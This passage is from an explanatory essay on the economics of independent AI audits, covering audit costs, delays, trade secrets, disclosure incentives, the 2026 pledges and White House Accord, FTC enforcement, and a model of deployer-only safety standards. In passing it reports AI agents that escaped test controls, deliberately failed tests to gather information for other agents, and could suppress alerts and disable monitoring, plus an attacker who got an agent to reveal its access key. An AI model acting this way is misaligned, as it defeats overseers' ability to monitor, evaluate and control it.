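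*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a much larger figure. Each leading company would pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund for assessments. For companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, this comes to about $10 million to $50 million each, which the paper compares to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. This is a proposed contribution, not an estimate of what any particular audit costs, but it suggests how much broad, continuing audits could cost without becoming a large expense for these companies. A single $1 million audit would be at most about 0.005 percent of the same capital spending.

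### Computing power and staff time

Computing costs are likely to rise as models improve. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, evaluators told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that larger tests were using so much computing power that good tests of hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

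Testing several agents together is harder still. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told Huo that each step from a model to a whole system to a group of agents adds sources of variation to the results. This raises the cost of an audit, because the number of test runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the spread in the results. If the spread doubles, an auditor needs four times as many runs.

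Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test. In the harder version, a model must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the test would involve real software that other people depend on.

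The developer's employees have to explain the records, extract the data and give the auditors access. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and asked for new data several times. Another researcher helped them check a sample of the 18.8 million message-board entries that didn't look like messages. Suppose that nine people each gave half a day and two engineers each spent ten working days on data and access, or 24.5 days in total. At $4,000 a day for a senior employee, including overheads, this comes to about $98,000. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

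The timing may matter more than the number of days. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI's staff for helping during an unusually busy period, when the company was still conducting its own investigation. The people best able to answer an auditor's questions were probably also the people OpenAI most needed for that investigation, and a daily rate doesn't include the value of the work they would otherwise have done.

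### The supply of auditors

Funding for evaluators has grown quickly. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that the organization's three main areas of work, including risk assessment, could each use about $5 million in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 the organization had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times the combined estimate for those three areas.

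Other groups have also grown. By December 2024, Apollo Research had added five full-time employees in six months, but it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders spent much of their time fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). By May 2026, it was about to open an office in Washington and expected to hire again later in the year (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models, received a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, after a separate $600,000 for computing in July (Epoch AI, *Support us*).

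Skilled people are harder to find than these sums suggest. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the main limit on METR's work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising was part of the difficulty because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. The $71 million should help with salaries, but auditors still compete with AI companies' safety teams for many of the same people.

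Auditors have little capacity. METR, for example, lists only eight reviews and tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, monitoring systems or risk reports from March to early November 2026, not counting the Hugging Face investigation. A small provider that wanted METR's reviewers might have to wait months, whatever it was willing to pay.

### Delay to a release

Evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blamed the voluntary arrangement, in which evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies to keep their access. The shorter testing time is what one would expect if companies had decided that extra testing wasn't worth the delay, though it doesn't prove that they did.

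Delaying a release can be expensive. Suppose a leading provider has revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and its next model will raise that by 10 percent. If half of the additional revenue is profit, each day of delay costs the provider $5 million, and two weeks cost $70 million. The loss would be smaller if customers waited and bought the same amount later, and larger if a rival released a comparable model first and some customers left permanently.

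Some audits cause no delay. An auditor can test the company's monitoring systems while the company prepares a release, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing to happen during training, which would leave less work for the final weeks before release. Testing that early could also cause delay, though, because a bad result halfway through training could lead the company to stop a very expensive run.

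Faster model access can also save time. If the rate limit were the only constraint, the analysis that took METR's team one day at 400 million tokens a minute would have taken ten days at 40 million. If each day of delay costs $5 million, a provider that needs the results before a release should be willing to supply several hundred thousand dollars' worth of credits to get them a day sooner. The people who have to check the analysis can't speed up in the same way.

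A developer may also delay a release because the auditor found a fault. Counting all of that delay as a cost of the audit would be misleading, because a serious fault might otherwise have forced the developer to withdraw the model after customers had built products on it. Fixing a fault before release is often cheaper.

### Trade secrets

A provider that hosts embedded evaluators has to pay for supervision and secure equipment to protect its training methods, and it accepts some risk that information will leak anyway.

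Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves because several AI companies give them access to their models. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had broken into one of its systems through an app built largely with AI. A flaw had disabled the app's login check, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an AI agent on the system for its access key, got it, and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 of credits that a model developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that the attacker saw no sensitive information. The breach could have been much worse if the key had given access to an unreleased model.

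This risk is very hard to quantify. If a leaked training method would cost a provider $1 billion in lost advantage and an audit adds a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, the expected cost is $1 million. If the audit adds a 1 percent chance, the expected cost is $10 million. The METR theft shows that the chance isn't zero, but a provider can't tell from a single incident which estimate is closer.

Companies can reduce the risk by limiting what auditors see or publish. In the Hugging Face case, the private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. This protected OpenAI, and readers lost fairly little because they could still follow the argument.

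Strict secrecy rules can also make employees afraid to help evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. If Balesni is right about the fear, the company's evaluators will need more time to learn the same things, and the company will bear part of the added expense.

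### A bad finding in public

Besides what a court might do with an unfavorable report, bad publicity can drive away customers and staff and lead to new regulation. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to separate the cost of the audit from the cost of the event. On August 7, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put OpenAI's losses in the "millions" in its headline. METR published its report on August 26, so the report cannot have caused those losses.

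METR's report did give newspapers new and alarming material, such as agents that ruined their own chances of passing a test so they could gather information for the others. Soon afterward, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that the incident could lead to legislation, and complained that companies still report such incidents voluntarily. Some of this attention might have come anyway, because OpenAI published its own 38-page report at the same time.

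A published audit adds most to a provider's expected costs when it reveals a fault that outsiders don't know about and probably wouldn't have discovered. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious fault, which an audit would certainly find and publish, and that the publicity would cost the provider $50 million. The expected cost with an audit is $10 million. Without one, the fault might still come out, probably in a worse way, perhaps after an accident that costs the provider $80 million in lost business. If a hidden fault comes to light half the time, the expected cost without an audit is $8 million, so the audit adds only $2 million. If it comes to light one time in ten, the expected cost without an audit is $1.6 million, so the audit adds $8.4 million.

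Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that the worry affected their judgment when they drafted and edited the report. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't know how the report would have read without that worry. This drawback of voluntary access affects readers rather than OpenAI.

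### Large and small providers

The burden of these costs depends greatly on the company's size. The next table compares the hypothetical leading provider with one that has a ten-thousandth of its revenue. Both buy the $300,000 audit from the travel example, use $100,000 of staff time and delay a release by two weeks. The table assumes the new model is worth the same share of revenue to each company, and it leaves out leaks and bad publicity.

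| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $36.5 billion | $3.65 million |
| Audit fee, including computing | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Staff time | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Two-week delay | $70 million | $7,000 |
| Total | $70.4 million | $407,000 |
| Share of yearly revenue | 0.2 percent | 11 percent |

The fee hardly matters to the large provider, which would save far more if the auditor started two weeks earlier than if the audit were free. It also has more business to lose from a leak or bad press. This is probably why the arguments over OpenAI's agreements have been much more about access, secrecy and publication than about price.

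For the small provider, the fee is more than 40 times the cost of the delay and could easily determine whether it buys an audit. On these assumptions, the two costs are equal for a company with revenue of about $156 million a year. Below that, a cheaper audit helps more than a faster one. Commenters cited by NTIA suggested ways to lower the price, such as building on records that the company already keeps and offering audits in tiers. A narrower audit that cost the small provider $50,000 in fees and $20,000 in staff time would reduce the total cost to about 2 percent of its revenue, even with the same delay, but would give its customers assurance about fewer claims.

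## When an audit pays for itself without any legal duty

Even when no law requires an audit, a developer will buy one if it expects to gain more than the audit costs. The audit may prevent an expensive accident or lead customers, investors and job candidates to trust the company more.

### The developer's share of the harm

Suppose an accident would do harm worth H, and an audit would lower the probability of the accident by Δp. The audit is then worth Δp × H to society as a whole. But the developer bears only a share of the harm, s, so it will pay an auditor to find faults only if

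s × Δp × H > C,

where C is everything the audit costs the developer, including staff time and delay.

In an invented example, H is $10 billion, C is $2 million, and Δp is 0.001, which means the audit cuts the probability of the accident from, say, 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The audit prevents $10 million of expected harm, so society's net gain is $8 million. A developer that bears 5 percent of the harm would save only $500,000 in expected losses, less than the audit costs, and would turn it down. The developer would break even if it bore 20 percent of the harm.

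Even if nobody can sue it, a developer bears some of the harm through lost customers, repairs and a damaged reputation. OpenAI lost money after the Hugging Face attack, but the attack also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. Legal rules can raise the developer's share of the harm, s, by making it pay for harm to others.

A developer also chooses how much auditing to buy. The next table adds a narrower and a deeper audit to the example, for a developer that bears 20 percent of the harm.

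| Audit | Cost | Fall in probability | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $1 million | 0.0006 | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| Standard | $2 million | 0.001 | $10 million | $2 million |
| Deep | $5 million | 0.0015 | $15 million | $3 million |

The developer would make $200,000 on the narrow audit, break even on the standard one, and lose $2 million on the deep one, so the narrow audit is its best choice. The best audit for society is the deep one, which is worth $10 million more than it costs. A developer that buys an audit voluntarily may therefore still buy much less auditing than society would want.

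The decision is also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. No developer has enough experience of $10 billion accidents to measure a change of 1 in 1,000 in their probability. If its engineers think the audit would reduce the risk by only half as much, the developer will buy it only if it bears at least 40 percent of the harm. Delay matters even more. If the audit holds up a release by one day, at the $5 million a day assumed earlier for a large provider, C rises to $7 million and the break-even share to 70 percent. With a two-day delay, the developer wouldn't buy the audit even if it bore all the harm.

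An accident at one company can hurt its rivals too. Brundage and colleagues cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal and warn that distrust after such failures spreads across companies and can last for years. Suppose six developers each face the $2 million decision in the example, and an accident at any one of them costs each developer 5 percent of the harm. If only one developer buys an audit, it pays $2 million to avoid $500,000 of its own expected losses. If all six buy audits, each still pays $2 million but avoids $3 million of expected losses, because the other five audits protect it as well.

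All six companies would therefore gain from an agreement to have audits. But each would gain more by skipping its own audit while the other five had theirs, since it would save $2 million and lose only $500,000 of protection. So a voluntary agreement can fail even if it would benefit every company that signs it.

### What buyers infer from silence

An audit can also pay for itself by proving to buyers that a model is good. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, explain why nearly every seller in a market can face pressure to offer such proof. If a seller could prove that its product is good and doesn't, buyers will suspect that the product is bad.

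Suppose providers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each provider knows its own model's score. Buyers will pay a price equal to a model's score if an audit reveals it. Otherwise, they will pay a price equal to the average score of all unaudited models. An audit costs 10.

If nobody has an audit, every model sells for 50. A provider with a score of 90 can do better by paying 10 for an audit and selling for 90, and so can every other provider above 60. Once those providers buy audits, the remaining unaudited models score from 0 to 60, and their price falls to 30. Now every provider above 40 gains from an audit. The price of unaudited models falls to 20, then to 15, and eventually to 10, when they score from 0 to 20. A provider with a score of 20 then keeps 10 with or without an audit, and every provider above 20, or four in five, buys one.

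In Grossman's and Milgrom's basic argument, proving quality costs nothing, so sellers keep disclosing theirs until only the very worst seller has no reason to. This requires no law, since each one discloses because better sellers already have.

Many of the providers that buy audits would nevertheless prefer a market without audits. A provider with a score of 40 used to sell for 50 and now keeps 30 after paying the auditor. Only providers scoring above 60 are better off. Buyers pay 50 on average with or without audits, while providers spend an average of 8 on audits, so providers as a group lose money if the models stay the same.

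Audits benefit society mainly by giving providers a reason to improve their models. Without audits, a provider that raises its model's score from 30 to 70 still sells it for 50, so it has no commercial reason to pay for the improvement. With audits, the same improvement raises the price by 40, so it is worth making even if it costs 25. Audits can therefore make models safer even when they find no faults that the provider didn't already know about.

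### Unread reports, hidden reports and pass marks

This argument depends on buyers reading and understanding the audit. Suppose only half of each provider's customers do, and the rest pay 50 for any model. An audit then affects the price of only half of a provider's sales, so only providers above 40 buy one. The cutoff rises to 80 if a quarter of customers read audits, and no provider buys one if a fifth or fewer do.

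Few travel agencies would read a 91-page report like METR's on the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit come with a standard public summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions. This would let more customers use the audit, and the share who can use it matters as much to the provider's decision as the audit's price.

The argument also assumes that buyers know a silent provider could have proved its quality. But auditors have little capacity, so a provider may be silent because it couldn't get an audit. Suppose auditors can examine only half of all providers, audits are free, and buyers can't tell which providers were audited. Providers that score below about 41 will hide their scores. All the silent providers then sell for about 41, even one that scored 5, because many of them have decent models that no auditor had time to examine.

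A provider can rule out this excuse by announcing the audit before anyone knows the result. The contract also has to stop the provider from blocking publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

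Some of Anthropic's evaluators lack these rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms, so Anthropic could block an unfavorable review. But it has announced the work, so readers would at least notice if no review appeared.

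An audit that everybody reads may still reveal very little, and Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) explains why an auditor might prefer this. In his model, a single auditor sets its own fee and decides what to disclose. Suppose the auditor gives every provider the same certificate, and buyers assume that any AI model without one is worthless. A certified AI model is worth 50 on average, so the auditor can charge just under 50 and every provider will pay. The auditor takes nearly all the money, and buyers learn nothing. Lizzeri also finds that competition between auditors can lead them to reveal everything.

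METR doesn't fit this model well, because it charges no fee. But a commercial auditor with few competitors would have some reason to sell a certificate that almost everyone can get.

Even an honest pass mark can weaken the incentive to improve, because it rewards improvement in models that fall just short but not in those that already pass. Suppose the mark is 60, and models that pass are worth 80 on average while the rest are worth 30. A provider with a score of 59 can charge 50 more by gaining one point, while a provider at 75 gets nothing for reaching 95.

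### Sales, procurement and investors

The prices in this example are invented, and it is much less clear how much real customers will pay for an audited AI model. Brundage and colleagues claim that audits can win over hesitant businesses and government agencies, help a provider stand out in competitive bids, lower its cost of capital and help it get insurance. Without audits, they argue, careful developers have higher costs, while careless ones can make the same safety claims and spend less.

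The paper supports these claims mostly with reasoning and comparisons to other industries, not with figures on AI sales. A provider needs to know whether customers avoid unaudited AI models, as some avoid goods without an Underwriters Laboratories certificate. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that audit or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company. These organizations would benefit if developers believed the claims, though that doesn't make the claims wrong.

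Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the market gives some developers little reason to buy audits. Some, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not focus on business customers or even on outside customers, and others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive fields such as health and defense. They would have little need to recommend this if government buyers already insisted on audits, so government contracts look more like a possible future return on an audit than a present one.

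The extra sales needed to cover an audit's cost are easier to calculate. The large provider in the last section spent $400,000 on fees and staff time. If half of any extra revenue is profit, it needs $800,000 of new sales to recover this, or about 0.002 percent of its yearly revenue. A single corporate contract could be enough. If the audit also delays a release by two weeks, the provider needs about $141 million of new sales, or 0.4 percent of its yearly revenue. The small provider, whose total cost is $407,000, would have to increase its sales by 22 percent. The commercial case is quite plausible for a large provider whose audit causes no delay, but weak for a small one unless a major customer insists on an audit.

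The potential return from investors is larger still. If investors value a $500 billion company 0.1 percent higher because of an audit, the audit has added $500 million. Brundage and colleagues write that investors are increasingly interested in AI risk, but that interest does not necessarily raise a company's share price. An audit with bad findings could also lower the price.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says that he asks new recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always soon become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

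Amodei is well placed to see this happen, but he is also defending his company's strategy. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that job candidates at Anthropic may mention a safety practice because they have to fit the company's culture. Other companies could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. A company that believes it is losing good researchers because it lacks audits still has a reason to buy them, even if it is wrong.

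### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026, several companies promised outside scrutiny although none was legally required to be audited. On September 12, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This was the first step of a plan to slow the development of more capable AI so that safety work could keep up. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but announced no policy of his own.

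On September 29, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
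- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force, according to the National Law Review. It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also doesn't say who counts as an independent auditor, describe how one should test a model, or require anyone to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

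The outside auditor also applies something like a pass mark, which each company sets for itself. A company with modest controls would get the same result as one with ambitious controls, provided both sets worked as intended. A buyer comparing two favorable results would learn little about which model is safer.

The September 12 pledges covered fewer companies but promised more, since evaluators with an employee's access could look for problems that the company's controls were never designed to catch. In the agreements that followed, Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to giving evaluators that access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

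### Why the companies made these promises

AI companies already had business customers, investors and job candidates in December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues found that auditing in the full sense they defined did not exist. If ordinary commercial returns had been large enough on their own to justify a full audit, at least one developer would probably have bought one by then.

The Hugging Face attack is a much better explanation. Amodei gave it as one of his reasons, along with AI's growing role in AI development. An accident of this kind can change a developer's estimate of what an audit would prevent. If the estimate of Δp in the earlier example rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the audit pays for itself once the developer bears 5 percent of the harm, rather than 20 percent. The attack also led other companies to admit to similar problems, according to ITPro, so they had reason to worry about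 their own models.

But Amodei had started to argue for outside tests before the attack. In June 2026, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, The Decoder reports. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. As evidence, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity around the world.

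Anthropic is unlikely to have promised audits simply to avoid regulation, since its chief executive was already asking for regulation in the June essay. A company may still want to influence which regulation it gets. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden a significant amount of state law. However, thezvi also writes that Amodei opposed broad federal preemption in November. A careful developer also has a simpler reason to ask for a law. In the example with six developers, each gains if all of them have audits, but none can trust the other five to continue without enforcement.

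Fear of regulation better explains the Accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes it as an attempt to protect Americans while avoiding heavy regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the White House's terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." A company that signed took on a flexible commitment and perhaps gained more time before Congress acted. Signing didn't remove the risk of legislation, because the Accord's text mentions that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

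The pledges of September 12 came 17 days before the Accord, so the Accord can't have caused them unless the companies already knew it was coming. It probably did influence what followed. OpenAI wrote that its November assessments also supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to do the assessments, but a company can mention a commitment that its work happens to satisfy, whatever its reason for doing the work.

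The evidence for staff pressure is thin but suggestive. Altman said that slowing AI development had been a major topic of discussion inside OpenAI in the weeks before his pledge, but he didn't say whether employees or managers had raised it. Competition for staff and customers would also help explain why he matched Anthropic so quickly. Once one leading company has promised to let evaluators in, people may wonder why its closest rival hasn't, much as buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument become suspicious of a seller who discloses nothing.

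Anthropic's pledge could attract investors or put them off. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a public share offering around the time of the pledge. Outside evaluators might reassure investors who fear a disaster. But Amodei made the promise in an essay that called for slower progress, which could worry investors hoping for rapid growth.

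OpenAI was also under legal pressure, even though it had no duty to be audited. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed the company later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The events of that autumn are therefore poor evidence of what customers and investors can achieve by themselves. Most likely, accidents made outside scrutiny urgent, competition led OpenAI to match Anthropic, and politics brought in the other four companies. If so, the companies' interest in audits could fade after a long period without a serious accident.

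### When a broken promise becomes deceptive

A company that breaks a voluntary promise to hire an auditor may violate a law that isn't specific to AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under the agency's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that could affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company's product caused an accident. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that publishing the Accord's commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that fail to keep them.

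Suppose a travel agency chooses a provider partly because the provider's website says an independent auditor checks its safety controls every year, but the provider canceled the audits two years ago and never updated the website. This would be a strong case, because the statement is false, a sensible customer would believe it, and it affected the sale.

The FTC's case is harder if the provider only promised to hire an auditor in the future, because a broken promise isn't necessarily deceptive. The case would be stronger if the FTC could show that the provider never intended to keep the promise or let customers go on believing it had kept it. A provider that openly withdraws a promise before customers rely on it any further probably deceives nobody. This limit matters because AI companies do withdraw safety promises. thezvi discusses the criticism that a new version of Anthropic's safety policy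 dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop development on its own if the company could not give enough assurance about risk.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. The Accord requires "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would decide whether a company's controls meet that standard. It also asks whether a favorable audit means the government won't sue. Because the Accord doesn't say who counts as an independent auditor, a company could hire a friendly consultant for two days and claim it had kept its word. Anthropic's statement that it cannot veto METR's findings is much easier to check, since METR could contradict it.

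The penalty may be too small to matter. In the example with six developers, a company that skips its audit while the others keep the agreement gains $1.5 million. A 20 percent chance of having to pay $10 million would remove the temptation, because the expected penalty is $2 million. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. A first case would still bring legal costs and bad publicity, which may be enough to deter a company that depends on its reputation. It is doubtful, though, that the FTC would bring such a case under an administration that has just told the industry to police itself.

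States can bring similar cases under their own laws. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on a state law that prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, The Vanguard USA reports. No court has ruled on the suit, and it concerns a claim about how OpenAI tested its models rather than a promise to hire an auditor. But much the same reasoning would apply to a company that falsely claimed to have independent audits.

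The suit may also make companies more careful about what they publish. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should promise and disclose less. That would be bad for customers, who need specific statements to compare providers.

If courts do enforce such promises, however, customers can learn more from them. When nothing happens to a company that breaks its word, a careless company can promise an audit as easily as a careful one. Once courts penalize broken promises, the careless company has to pay for the audit, risk the penalty or make no promise. Customers could then reasonably give more weight to a promise that names the auditor, the date and the right to publish than to the Accord's "robust internal controls."

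## When the rules bind only the firms that use the model

If the law holds only the ten travel agencies responsible for their chatbots, one might expect the provider to neglect safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases this expectation on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law. Under that analysis, liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and a party with no exposure to liability will tend to invest too little in prevention. The provider can fix a fault for all ten agencies at once, so a rule that exempts it seems like a mistake.

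Economic models by Laufer and colleagues and by Tsoy give different results for rules that bind only deployers, the firms that use a provider's AI model. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard for deployers can leave the final product less safe than no standard. In Tsoy's model, rules for deployers never reduce total safety investment, and they can lead the provider to invest more even though nobody can sue it.

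Both models concern safety investment, such as extra training, rather than audits. They are a good guide to audits that find faults for engineers to fix. They are of little use for understanding audits that a provider buys as proof of care, because both assume everyone can already see how safe the provider's AI model is.

### A weak standard for deployers

Laufer and colleagues start from their earlier *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), a model of how a provider and a deployer share the work and the revenue of an AI product, and add a regulator. Events happen in this order:

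1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the deployer, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The provider builds the AI model and brings it to safety level x.
4. The deployer adapts it, brings it to a final safety level y, and sells the product.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × y, and the provider receives a share δ of it. The cost of safety rises with the square of the improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. The profits are:

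provider's profit = δry − c₀x²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The provider raises safety to 0.25 for the same reason. The product's final safety level is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

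Now the regulator requires the deployer to bring the product's safety to 0.49. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule lets the provider invest nothing and leave the deployer to raise safety all the way from 0 to 0.49. The deployer will do so because it still earns 0.0049 and would earn nothing if it withdrew. The provider gives up 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. Its profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

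| Minimum standard | Provider's safety level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The top and bottom rows are worked examples from the paper. The three rows between them are calculated from its formulas, with the revenue split held at one half.

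Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring. They prove that in the simplest version of their model, whenever both companies get some of the revenue, there is a standard for deployers below the unregulated safety level that makes the product less safe. The proof generalizes the trade in the example. Any outcome in which the deployer exceeds the standard was already available without the rule, so it gives the provider no reason to change course. The rule adds only the option of making the deployer do just enough to comply. When the standard is slightly below the unregulated level, that option costs the provider very little revenue and saves it a good part of its investment.

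If revenue is split equally, every standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by about a quarter when the standard is just above 0.375. If the provider gets only a fifth of the revenue, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.5, because the provider does little safety work even without a standard.

The direction of the effect is more dependable than the size of the provider's cut in safety investment. In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, the companies know the rule is in force and choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The provider's share then rises to 351/400, or about 88 percent, and it invests 0.245 in safety instead of 0.25, whereas a provider with a fixed half share would stop investing. The final product's safety still falls to 0.49.

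A standard of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe, since the deployer has to reach at least the unregulated level. But it can lead the provider to do less. With an equal split, the provider invests less than the 0.25 it would invest without a rule until the standard reaches about 0.93. At a standard of 1, it invests about 0.29, which is just enough to keep the deployer from dropping out. The product is then twice as safe as it was without a rule, and the provider's profit more than doubles, but the deployer earns nothing. Above a standard of 2, the companies can't make a profit, so the product isn't offered.

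Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 cases of a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. The standard backfired when it was weak and applied mostly to the deployer. In a separate example with one provider and three deployers in different fields, a standard for deployers alone made two of the three products less safe. When they varied how safety and performance affect each other's costs, a provider not subject to a standard invested only in performance and left safety to the deployer.

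### Standards for both companies

A standard of 0.5 for the provider alone raises final safety from 0.50 to 0.75, but it cuts the provider's profit by a third and gives the deployer a windfall. If the law also requires the deployer to reach 1, final safety is double what it would be with no rule, and each company earns 0.25, a third more.

Neither the provider nor the deployer can trust the other to do its part. If the provider invests 0.5, expecting the deployer to bring the product to 1, the deployer earns more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125 instead of 0.25). The provider is then left with 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement, so it won't invest 0.5. Binding only the deployer doesn't solve the problem, because the provider would then cut its investment to 0.29 and take all the profit.

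The pair of standards works as a commitment device, which stops people from going back on a promise. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any revenue split that gives each company a share. The regulator sets the provider's required level slightly above what the provider would have chosen, and raises the deployer's by twice as much. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

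A contract might achieve the same thing if somebody could check that both companies had kept it. In the example, the two companies together earn 0.125 more under the standards, so they would pay up to that amount for a reliable check. An audit could provide that check, but it would have to cover the deployer's finished product as well as the provider's model.

### Liability for deployers and the price of a safer model

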